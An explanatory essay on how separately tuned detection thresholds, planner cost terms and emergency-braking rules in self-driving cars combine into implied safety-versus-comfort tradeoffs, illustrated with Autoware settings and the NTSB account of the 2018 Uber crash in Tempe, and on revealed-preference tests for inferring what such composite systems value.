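# What a system values when its tradeoffs come from separately built parts

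## How separate thresholds and cost terms add up to a tradeoff

Many automated systems consist of parts that different people built for different jobs. A self-driving car has separate software for finding objects in camera images and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), forecasting where those objects will go, and choosing a path and speed. It usually also has a final check that can trigger an emergency stop. Hospitals, advertising platforms and organ-allocation schemes use similar chains, some of which include people. A module is a part with its own task and tuning. A composite system is one whose behaviour results from several modules, including any people, acting together.

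A self-driving car that brakes at every faint hint of a pedestrian protects pedestrians but gives its passengers a miserable ride. If it waits for near-certainty, the ride is smooth but the car will eventually hit someone. One team may have set a threshold, a cut-off on a score below which a module ignores something or does not act. Another may have set a cost term, a number in the planner's objective that penalises one kind of outcome, such as hard braking. Together, these determine how the car balances pedestrian safety against passenger comfort, though perhaps nobody weighed the two. It is then unclear what could justify calling that balance a value of the car, or of anyone.

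### The chain from sensor to brake

Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, is a useful example because its developers publish the settings. In version 2.0.0, according to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, detectors find objects in each frame of sensor data and output each object's position, shape and class, such as car or pedestrian. A tracker links these detections over time and estimates speeds. A prediction module then extends each object's path along the lanes of a map, and the planner receives the resulting list. A separate emergency-braking module runs its own collision check on lidar points or predicted objects and can send an emergency stop signal.

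Planners combine absolute limits with preferences that can be met to varying degrees. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes the approach at Five, a British self-driving company. Hard constraints define which driving is feasible and safe, and rule out hitting other road users. Soft constraints cover desirable qualities such as steady progress and low jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The team combines several optimisation methods, "each tuned to different specifications".

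Engineers build cars this way largely because, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out, they can replace an algorithm inside one module without extensive changes elsewhere. The drawback is that modules pass little information to each other. A detector, for example, typically passes on only a box and a class label. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) adds that thresholding between modules can lose information and that separate training leaves the modules with misaligned objectives. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) also identifies "inconsistent optimization objectives" as a problem. Partly for these reasons, the field has been moving towards jointly trained systems.

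The usual evaluation targets show the misalignment. Following common practice, *DriveMamba* (2026) evaluates detection by average precision and related scores, motion prediction by the distance between predicted and actual positions, and planning by the collision rate and the distance from a reference path. The people who train the detector therefore work towards average precision. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. By the formula in *PAVE* (2025), average precision is precision averaged over every level of recall, from reporting almost nothing to reporting almost everything. A detector can therefore get an excellent score before anyone has picked the cut-off it will use in a car. Standard detection scores also "treat all errors equally", according to *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating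 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), so a missed pedestrian just ahead of the bumper counts no more than one on the far pavement.

The cut-offs are often chosen by the integrator, the engineer who fits the stack to a particular vehicle. The walkthrough in Autoware's *perception tuning* begins with a car that stops on an empty road because the software mistakes some lidar points on the ground for obstacles. It fixes this by raising the steepest slope that the filter accepts as ground from 10 to 30 degrees, with a warning to be careful about raising it. In Autoware's *planning tuning*, the integrator reduces the planner's preferred distance from objects because the vehicle is small and would otherwise fail to get past them. Both changes are sensible fixes for local problems, but they also shift the balance between stopping unnecessarily and hitting something.

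Developers can tune a detector's cut-off for its effect on the planner. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) tests a series of cut-offs and keeps the one with the best score on PKL, a measure of how much detection errors change a planner's output. This links the two modules, but it still doesn't specify how bad a collision is relative to a hard stop.

### What a threshold implies about costs

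A threshold contains such a price whether or not anyone wrote it down. Take a car approaching something that may be a person, and let p be the probability that a person is in the path. Write C_miss for the cost of driving on when a person is there and C_false for the cost of braking when nobody is, and let the two correct decisions cost nothing. Driving on then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Braking is the best choice when

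p × C_miss ≥ (1 − p) × C_false.

At the threshold, t, the two sides are equal: t × C_miss = (1 − t) × C_false. Dividing gives

C_miss / C_false = (1 − t) / t.

This is the implied cost ratio, meaning how much worse one error would have to be than the other for the observed behaviour to be the best choice. Engineers more often start with known costs and calculate the threshold as C_false / (C_false + C_miss), a rule that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. If false alarms have four times the cost of misses, the threshold is 0.8, an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021). *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) has a more general version with a separate value for each of the four outcomes. Only the differences between the right and the wrong decision matter, so the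 cost of correct decisions can be set to zero.

C_false represents a real harm. Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, studied city buses, where a false activation of automatic emergency braking subjects passengers to harsh braking and lowers acceptance of the system. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers both errors in its final rule on emergency braking for light vehicles, which has a no-contact requirement for pedestrians and a separate requirement on false activation.

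Suppose a planning team judges that hitting a person is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. That ratio is far too low, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The team sets the planner's threshold for stopping at 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. A detection team upstream has found that weak detections make the tracker follow too many objects that don't exist, so its detector deletes every detection that scores below 0.5.

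For an object with p = 0.3, the expected cost of driving on is 0.3 × 99 = 29.7 needless stops, and the expected cost of braking is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. By the planning team's own figures, driving on is more than forty times as costly as braking, but the car drives on because the object is missing from the planner's list. In a thousand such cases, the car would hit 300 people and avoid 700 needless stops.

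The planner's threshold of 0.01 has no effect here, because objects below 0.5 never reach the planner and objects above 0.5 always exceed its threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.001, for a ratio of 999, would not change how the car drives. The car brakes only at 0.5 or above, so its implied ratio is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1, which means it behaves as if hitting a person were as bad as a needless stop.

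Suppose the detector also has a stricter cut-off, 0.8, for anything it labels "unknown object", since most unknown objects are plastic bags and exhaust fumes. For that class the implied ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the unknown object is a person the detector failed to recognise, the car behaves as if a needless stop were four times as bad as hitting them. No one chose this ratio or the earlier ratio of 1. Trouble classifying a pedestrian also played a part in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road.

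The same arithmetic applies when several modules run in series and each can drop an object. The whole system then has the largest threshold in the chain and the smallest implied ratio. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) formalises the planner's side of this with a braking controller in which every object imposes a demand, and the largest demand determines whether to keep speed, decelerate or brake hard. An empty scene has a demand of zero, and the controller receives the same input if an earlier module drops a pedestrian who was the only object in the scene.

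Adding a separate emergency check can push the implied ratio back up, because the car then brakes if either route triggers. It won't simply restore the 99, because the check has its own filters. According to *autoware autonomous emergency braking*, documentation from the Autoware developer TIER IV, the module discards lidar points too sparse to form a cluster and any cluster with no point above a set height.

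### Real settings, and why the formula needs care

Real cut-offs are similar to the invented ones. Autoware keeps objects from its default lidar detector, CenterPoint, at scores of 0.35 and above, and objects from its camera detector, BEVDet, at 0.2 and above. Another detector, BEVFusion, has a separate minimum score for each of seven object classes in each of four distance bands, and Autoware sets all 28 to 0.1 by default. If these scores were probabilities, the implied ratios would be about 1.9 for CenterPoint, 4 for BEVDet and 9 for BEVFusion.

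The formula requires p to be calibrated, meaning that a person really is there in 30% of the moments when the system outputs 0.3, but the system's confidence scores are not probabilities. According to Autoware's *lidar_centerpoint*, the "existence_probability" field in the CenterPoint package's output holds the neural network's confidence, "not probability". A score of 0.35 might correspond to a real object nine times in ten or one time in ten, and the implied cost ratio changes accordingly. The error can also differ by class. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) found that confidence in a multi-robot system depended on the type of object and was "not aligned with hazard", so a safety margin proportional to confidence would have been smallest around the closest and most dangerous class. Inferring a cost ratio from a cut-off therefore requires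 measuring calibration for each class first.

The cut-offs still matter a great deal. *Safe Perception* (2022) reports that, in tests, a lidar detector missed 90 objects inside a safety-relevant zone at a cut-off of 0.5 and 20 at a cut-off of 0.2. In one scene, changing the cut-off by 0.1 made the detector miss a truck directly in front of the vehicle.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested one planner with several detectors in simulation, passing it only detections that scored above a threshold fixed for each detector and class. With the same cost terms in both runs, the planner caused collisions in 6.9% of the test events when it received the true positions of all objects, and in 25.8% when it received the weakest detector's output. The threshold alone does not explain the gap, because that detector was poor at any setting.

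Planner settings can also exclude objects for reasons other than a score. By default, Autoware's *Road User Stop* module stops the car for pedestrians and bicycles but ignores motorcycles and unknown objects. It also suppresses sudden stops, and its developers list misclassification as a reason it may fail to stop. Another module, for static obstacles, cancels a planned stop if it would require braking beyond a set limit because, according to Autoware, the package is not meant for sudden emergency braking. Each rule makes sense if another module handles the cases it leaves out. But a braking limit that looks like a comfort setting affects safety whenever the detector picks up an obstacle late.

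Developers sometimes notice that two modules conflict and fix the problem. In Autoware, one module places a stop point just before a pedestrian crosswalk, but the obstacle module uses a longer safety distance and stops the car further back, so the car may never reach the first module's stop point. The developers added a parameter to reconcile the two distances.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

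Someone who says that the car in the example "values a smooth ride as much as a life" could mean that one of its modules weights the two equally, that the car as a whole behaves as if it did, or that somebody intended this tradeoff. Each claim needs different evidence and can be true without the others.

Reading the code or the training objective shows whether a module contains a weight, but the system's behaviour may not follow that weight. In the example, the planner contains a ratio of 99, and nothing in the car contains a ratio of 1. Zhu and colleagues score driving with explicit weights: 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, and 2 each for lane keeping and two comfort terms. They multiply the weighted average by a collision term, so a bad enough crash reduces the whole score to zero. As written, the score puts safety far above comfort. Yet when the team trained a planner further on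 it, the score rose from 0.784 to 0.809, mostly because comfort improved, while collisions in simulated driving rose from 7.8% to 12.2% of events. The score covered the full length of each planned path, but the car drives only about the first half-second of a plan before making a new one. Driving slightly too fast in that stretch barely changed the score, but the extra speed built up with each new plan.

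An as-if reading is a claim that the whole system behaves as if it had a certain weight, and it leaves open what is inside. The example car supports such a reading because it brakes for recognised people just as a single-module car with a ratio of 1 would. However, a car with a careless planner and a car with a careful planner behind a strict detector produce the same braking record, so an outsider can't tell them apart from any number of such records. Whether any amount of data could single out one answer is the problem of identification. This matters here because the repair for a careless planner doesn't help when the cause is a strict detector.

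The evidence for what developers intended lies in design documents and testimony, and the running system can differ from both. Autoware's developers planned a high confidence cut-off for camera-only detection to limit false positives, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one. Its camera detector has a lower cut-off than its lidar detector, 0.2 against 0.35, although scores from two different networks are not strictly comparable. An analyst who inferred the developers' intention from these settings would probably conclude the opposite of what they planned.

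Attributing a value to a composite system means claiming that the system gives one outcome priority over another in a stable way that predicts new choices. This is a stronger claim than an as-if reading. A ratio that fits last month's drives but not next month's does not meet this standard. People also disagree about whether the value would belong to the designers, the system or the observer.

### Working backwards from behaviour

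Revealed-preference inference, a method from economics, works out a ranking or a set of weights from the options a system chose and those it passed over, so it needs a record of the options as well as the choices. This is already difficult with the example car, because its planner never had "brake for the person" as an option. An analyst has to decide whether the car as a whole had that option.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates the reward function that would best explain a system's actions. It needs recorded sequences of situations and actions, a model of how actions change the situation, and an assumption about how competently the system pursues its reward. Some self-driving stacks use a closely related method. Hawasly and colleagues describe a prediction module that infers other drivers' likely destinations from the routes that would be rational for each destination.

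A behavioural audit measures how a system's outputs differ across chosen inputs or recorded situations, without first assuming an objective. It requires either the ability to feed the system inputs or a record large enough to contain comparable cases. Pham and colleagues built their procedure to save computation, but it works like an audit. They insert a hypothetical object at one position after another and note where the planner's action changes. On the example car, the same procedure would find the threshold of 0.01 but miss the detector's threshold of 0.5. An audit of the whole car has to start at the sensors, because objects inserted straight into the planner bypass the detector.

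## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's logs, video from inside and outside it, and Uber's own description of the design. Outsiders seldom get all of this, so the crash is a good test of how far we can determine what a system valued from complete records. The software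 was a development version and is now long out of date.

### What Uber designed the software to do

Lidar, radar and cameras detected objects, and the software labelled each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then forecast the object's path from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, and a goal that depended on its label, such as travelling along a lane. If a forecast path crossed the car's own, the planner changed the car's course or speed.

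When the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's tracking history, even if the object had been moving for seconds. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their measured speed to predict a crossing as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

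The analysis section of the NTSB report says the software could identify pedestrians and failed only to account for the possibility that they might cross mid-block. That places the gap in predicting paths rather than recognizing people. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, and one sentence in the NTSB report can also be read that way.

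Uber's software had separate rules for emergencies. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Braking at 7 m/s², about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, is a violent stop. The software responded to an emergency with one second of "action suppression", during which it held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber said it did this because false alarms could otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the crash less severe.

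The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module couldn't rank competing commands. That left the operator to respond in emergencies. The *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report by NTSB investigators, calls the operator "the primary countermeasure" in those situations. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. According to the NTSB, they got an alert only when the one-second action suppression ended, although IEEE Spectrum reported that the alert came at the start.

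### From first detection to impact

The log in the NTSB report shows the effects of these rules. The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking from its left to its right.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path forecast |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, with no tracking history |
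| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, with no tracking history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the planner steers to the right of it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around is no longer possible; action suppression begins |
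| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But each time the software relabelled her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways across the road and assumed she was either stationary or travelling along her lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was labelled as stationary. The planner chose to pass her on the right, which was reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking in that direction.

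Before it hit Herzberg, the car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph for a right turn at the next junction, following a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. An analyst with only the speed trace could easily have mistaken this for late, weak braking in response to her and inferred that the car gave her safety some small weight.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

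### Which setting carried the tradeoff

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and, based on its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of collision. Stopping in that distance takes steady braking of about 8.4 m/s². That figure is this report's own rough estimate, not the NTSB's, and it ignores the short delay before the brakes take effect. Uber's limit was 7 m/s², but Tempe police calculated that this car could average about 9 m/s² on that stretch of road. By this estimate, the car's brakes could just about have prevented a collision that counted as unavoidable under Uber's limit.

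A car that starts at speed v and brakes steadily at a rate a over a distance d hits at a speed of √(v² − 2ad). At 7 m/s², the impact speed would be about 7.8 m/s, or 17 mph. With the jerk limit it would be much higher, because braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car would have reached Herzberg before then.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
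|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph (recorded) |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

The 35 mph figure assumes that the car was not already braking. It was slowing gently for the turn, and counting that would bring the figure nearer to 30 mph. Even so, the jerk limit, which looks like a comfort setting, accounts for most of the difference between a severe impact and a much milder one. A car has about four fifths as much kinetic energy at 35 mph as at 39 mph, but only about a fifth as much at 17 mph.

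Yet relaxing the jerk limit alone would have changed nothing, because action suppression blocked braking for a second and the rule against braking for an unavoidable crash then blocked it again. Removing only suppression would have started the car's gradual slowdown a second earlier. Removing only the rule on unavoidable crashes would have allowed 0.2 seconds of braking, enough to slow the car by a fraction of a mile per hour under the jerk limit. Uber would have had to change both rules for a modest gain, and the jerk limit as well for a large one. Nobody could tell from any one of these settings how much weight the car's design gave to a life.

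The emergency rules mattered only because the software recognised the danger so late. The NTSB puts the car 243 feet (74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact. Stopping within that distance would have required braking at about 2.7 m/s², well within every limit. If the software had kept the tracking history and forecast a crossing at that point, the emergency rules might never have applied. Uber later re-ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that this version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the collision. That version contained many changes, so the result doesn't show what keeping the tracking history alone would have done.

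Even with late recognition, the crash need not have been severe. Volvo simulated how its disabled system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the outcome, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

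Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with most of these settings changed. It had removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and could forecast that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. That suggests the old compromise was unnecessary, but Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe, and false alarms may be harder to avoid at higher speeds.

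### Did the car value a smooth ride above a life?

The design records give this accusation some support. Uber knew that suppression would delay the response to real emergencies and accepted the delay to reduce false alarms. In the last 1.2 seconds, the software detected a bicycle directly in the car's path, but its rules prevented it from braking.

However, "a smooth ride" is a doubtful description of what Uber got in return. It had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so only the operator benefited from a smoother ride. Needless hard braking can also be dangerous. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't link those collisions to false alarms, but they show why an engineer might fear sudden stops for safety reasons.

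The supposed ranking also predicts the wrong behavior. A car that put smoothness above life would not brake at close to 7 m/s² for anyone, but Uber's car was designed to do so if that would avoid a collision without exceeding the jerk limit. The car could brake at 6.9 m/s² if a hazard called for it, but if the hazard called for 7.1, it did not brake for a second, and then perhaps slowed only gently. A planner that weighed discomfort against injury would not behave like this, because braking at 7 would still make the second crash less severe. The rule on unavoidable crashes would make sense if a collision at 39 mph were no worse than one at 17, since braking that couldn't prevent a crash would then gain nothing. Probably no one at Uber believed that, but it fits the rule better than a preference for comfort does.

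Misperception explains why the car didn't weigh Herzberg's life before the last 1.2 seconds. Until then, the planner's input contained no person on a collision course, so there was nothing to set against a smooth ride. Misperception doesn't excuse the last 1.2 seconds, when the input did contain a bicycle in the car's path. Even then, the suppression rule, as the NTSB describes it, depended on how much braking the car needed and not on what was in front of it, so an empty crate would have triggered it just as a cyclist would.

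Uber's reliance on the operator is harder to assess. If its engineers expected operators to handle 99 of every 100 real emergencies, holding back the brakes would have seemed a hundredth as dangerous, and any given braking threshold would imply a cost ratio a hundred times higher. The same rule could therefore come from engineers who cared a great deal about pedestrians and trusted the operators, or from engineers who cared less about pedestrians and trusted the operators less.

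Company records bear on whether such trust was reasonable. In autumn 2017 Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras. Between April 2017 and February 2018 that video showed 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. So Uber had evidence that its backstop was unreliable. This counts heavily against its management of risk, but it doesn't reveal how Uber ranked protecting pedestrians and avoiding false alarms.

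The NTSB divided responsibility in a similar way, although by regulation it does not assign fault or blame. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. The contributing factors it named included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It traced all of these to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

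The agency wrote that briefly suppressing braking "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a development system that is bound to raise false alarms. But the system was also designed not to brake for an unavoidable crash. Together, the two rules removed a layer of protection, and the agency found that the second had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The records therefore support the claim that Uber's test programme accepted slower responses to real emergencies in return for fewer false alarms, and left a poorly supervised employee to compensate for the slower responses. That doesn't mean the car ranked comfort above life, because no such ranking predicts what the car would have done in the next emergency.

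### Tracing a perception error through the planner

The NTSB worked out by hand how errors in recognising an object led to a bad plan in a single crash. Engineers can do this routinely, for example by judging each module only on the input it received. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing self-driving systems, checks whether the planner's path hits any object that the earlier modules reported, so their errors don't count against the planner. Uber's planner would have passed this check at 1.5 seconds before impact, because its path avoided the stationary object reported to it.

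Another way is to run the planner on two versions of the same scene and compare the results. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Pham Cong and Luong, 2026) does this with a low-resolution detector and a high-resolution one that uses more compute. The braking controller reacts to objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide ahead of the car. The paper scores each choice against the true scene, with penalties for braking too little, braking needlessly and changing command. In one test, switching to the high-resolution detector changed the score in only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across the test set-ups, between 34% and 62% of the changes were for the worse. In one frame the high-resolution detector found a bus that the other had missed, but the software misjudged its position and the controller braked hard, although the bus was not in the way.

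*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies the same idea to uncertainty about what is in a scene. Its method samples plausible versions of the scene and estimates how much the planner's cost would fall if the true version were known. In Tempe, the software needed to determine whether Herzberg was crossing. Uncertainty over whether she was a vehicle or a bicycle made little difference, because the software predicted that either would continue along the next lane.

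These methods need a score for the outcome that weighs false alarms against misses. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* scores the two separately, measuring a false alarm by the total speed the car would needlessly lose and a miss by the hardest braking the missed object would have required. In its examples, a phantom object that lasted 19 seconds would have led to 7.2 m/s of lost speed, and a vehicle that the detector missed for 16 seconds would have required braking of up to 2.4 m/s². The paper doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other, which Uber's engineers had to decide when they introduced action suppression.

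*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) treats the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, and scores a perception error by how far it shifts the planner's preference for the best action over the alternatives. The effect of an error therefore depends on the planner's settings. One test compared a "jerk-averse" car, which could brake at no more than 4 m/s², with a "collision-averse" car, which could brake at up to 6 m/s². For the jerk-averse car, the worst obstacle to fail to detect was one 30 metres ahead, which it could barely have avoided. Failing to detect an obstacle at 20 or 25 metres mattered less, because the car would have hit it anyway. This is a sensible measure of avoidable collisions, but it seems to give little weight to reducing the speed of a collision, which Uber's emergency rules also left out.

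Their method also detects errors that don't change the car's behaviour. In one of their worked examples, a car two metres wide approaches a traffic cone. Hitting the cone has a cost of 10 and a hard stop has a cost of 5. The cone is equally likely to be anywhere within 1.5 metres of the car's centre line, so the chance of hitting it is two thirds. Driving on has an expected cost of 6.7, which is 1.7 more than braking, so the car brakes. If the perception module wrongly places the cone within half a metre of the centre line, the expected cost of driving on rises to 10, which is 5 more than braking. The car still brakes, but the error triples the difference in expected cost.

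The same thing happened in fuller driving scenes. Li and Yang added phantom vehicles to a recorded scene, one on each side of the car. The car drove straight on, as it would have without them, so PKL, which compares the planner's outputs, barely changed. Their own score changed sharply because the planner heavily penalizes passing so close to other vehicles. They also asked ten human drivers to compare pairs of scenes where the two metrics ranked the errors differently. The drivers agreed with the new score 61% of the time.

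The new score requires access to the planner's utility function, which an outsider rarely has. Someone who sees only the car's choices would see it brake for the cone in both cases. But if the penalty for a hard stop were 7 instead of 5, only the car with the mistaken view would still brake.

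## When consistent modules produce inconsistent choices

An outsider who can't see a system's utility function can still check whether its choices fit any utility function at all. Revealed-preference inference depends on this check, and a car can fail it even if each of its modules is consistent.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in front of a self-driving car. The car can pass the van by using the oncoming lane, creep forward for a better view, or wait. Its planner ranks these options by time saved, with passing first, creeping second, and waiting last. A separate safety check rules out passing whenever the car can wait, since a car that can safely stay where it is doesn't need to enter the oncoming lane. The planner then chooses the highest-ranked option that remains.

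| Possible options | Example | Left after the check | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, creep | The car is on a level crossing and must not wait there | Pass, creep | Pass |
| Creep, wait | Traffic fills the oncoming lane | Creep, wait | Creep |
| Pass, wait | The van is too close for the car to creep | Wait | Wait |
| Pass, creep, wait | An ordinary street | Creep, wait | Creep |

The system picks pass over creep, creep over wait, and wait over pass. A utility function gives each option a number, and the system picks the option with the largest. To produce these choices, pass would need a larger number than creep, creep a larger number than wait, and wait a larger number than pass, which is impossible. Yet the planner always uses the same order, and the check always uses the same rule.

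The loop arises because the check deletes "pass" only when another option exists. A check that tested each option on its own, like the hard constraints in Five's planner, would either always delete "pass" or never delete it. The car's choices among the remaining options would then follow the planner's order.

An analyst could easily miss the loop. If the car's record included no level crossings, the analyst would see only the other three rows of the table and conclude that the car prefers creeping to waiting and waiting to passing. The first time the car stopped on a crossing behind a van, it would pull out into the oncoming lane, even though the analyst would have expected it to creep.

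### Testing for a consistent ranking

Economists test whether choices from a menu are consistent using the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). Under WARP, a chooser that picks x when y is available must never pick y when x is available. Two rows of the table are enough to show that the car violates this axiom. It creeps when all three options are available, but passes when only passing and creeping are.

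Other choices concern amounts, such as how a shopper divides a budget. The test for these is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Let p₁ be the prices on the first occasion and q₁ the amounts the shopper bought, and write p₁·q₂ for what the second purchase would have cost at the first prices. Suppose that

p₁·q₂ ≤ p₁·q₁, p₂·q₃ ≤ p₂·q₂, and so on up to pₙ₋₁·qₙ ≤ pₙ₋₁·qₙ₋₁.

Each inequality means the shopper could have afforded the next purchase in the chain but bought something else. GARP then requires that pₙ·q₁ ≥ pₙ·qₙ, which means that at the prices the shopper faced when making the last purchase, the first purchase would have cost at least as much as the last.

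Say bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2 on Monday, and the shopper buys one loaf and two cheeses for 5. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two loaves and one cheese, again for 5. Tuesday's basket would have cost 4 on Monday, and Monday's would have cost 4 on Tuesday. On each day the shopper turned down the other day's basket even though it was cheaper, so these purchases violate GARP.

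By Afriat's theorem, which Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out for engineers, purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they would maximise some utility function that increases with every good. The theorem also provides a way to construct one. The analyst looks for a utility level u and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases j and k

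uⱼ ≤ uₖ + λₖ pₖ·(qⱼ − qₖ).

Here λ is roughly the value of one more unit of money to spend. No numbers satisfy the inequalities for the shopper, because Tuesday's basket would have to be worth less than Monday's and Monday's less than Tuesday's. When such numbers do exist, the analyst can use them to build a utility function that fits every purchase.

Krishnamurthy applies this to radars that adapt to what they observe. An observer flies a drone in various ways and records how the radar responds, with the drone's maneuvers taking the place of prices. If the responses pass the test, the observer can estimate a set of possible utility functions and predict what the radar will do next. The method is attractive for composite systems because the observer doesn't need to know what is inside the radar.

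Passing GARP shows only that some utility function fits the recorded choices. Many others fit equally well, and the system may contain none of them. A record can also pass because it had little chance to fail. If prices never change and the shopper's budget grows every day, any purchases that use up the whole budget satisfy GARP.

If the record is accurate, failing the test shows that no fixed utility function of the permitted kind fits the choices. Krishnamurthy also develops a statistical version of the test for noisy measurements. A failure doesn't show that any module is faulty. It doesn't always mean that the system lacks a utility function either, because an engineer could design a radar to conceal one, a problem Krishnamurthy covers.

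### Can a finer description rescue any behaviour?

The analyst could make the car pass the test by describing its options more finely. If "waiting when the car could have passed" and "waiting when the car could have crept" are different outcomes, the car's choices no longer form a loop. With fine enough descriptions, any system would pass. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever a system actually does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else, even a broken thermostat maximises utility. If that is allowed, we learn nothing about a car from the claim that it maximises a utility function.

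The standard reply is that limits on what can count as an outcome give the claim its content. Afriat's theorem, for example, allows only amounts of goods as outcomes and requires that more of a good always be better. Without the second condition, as Krishnamurthy notes, a constant utility function would fit any record of choices, because every choice would be equally good.

Despite these limits, an analyst can sometimes rule out some ways of redescribing the options. Suppose the analyst has seen only the three choices between pairs, and may split one option into two outcomes according to whether one particular other option is available. There are six ways to do this, and all of them remove the loop. Each also predicts what the car will do when all three options are available: two predict that it will pass, two that it will wait, and two that it will creep. The car creeps, which rules out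 the four that predict passing or waiting.

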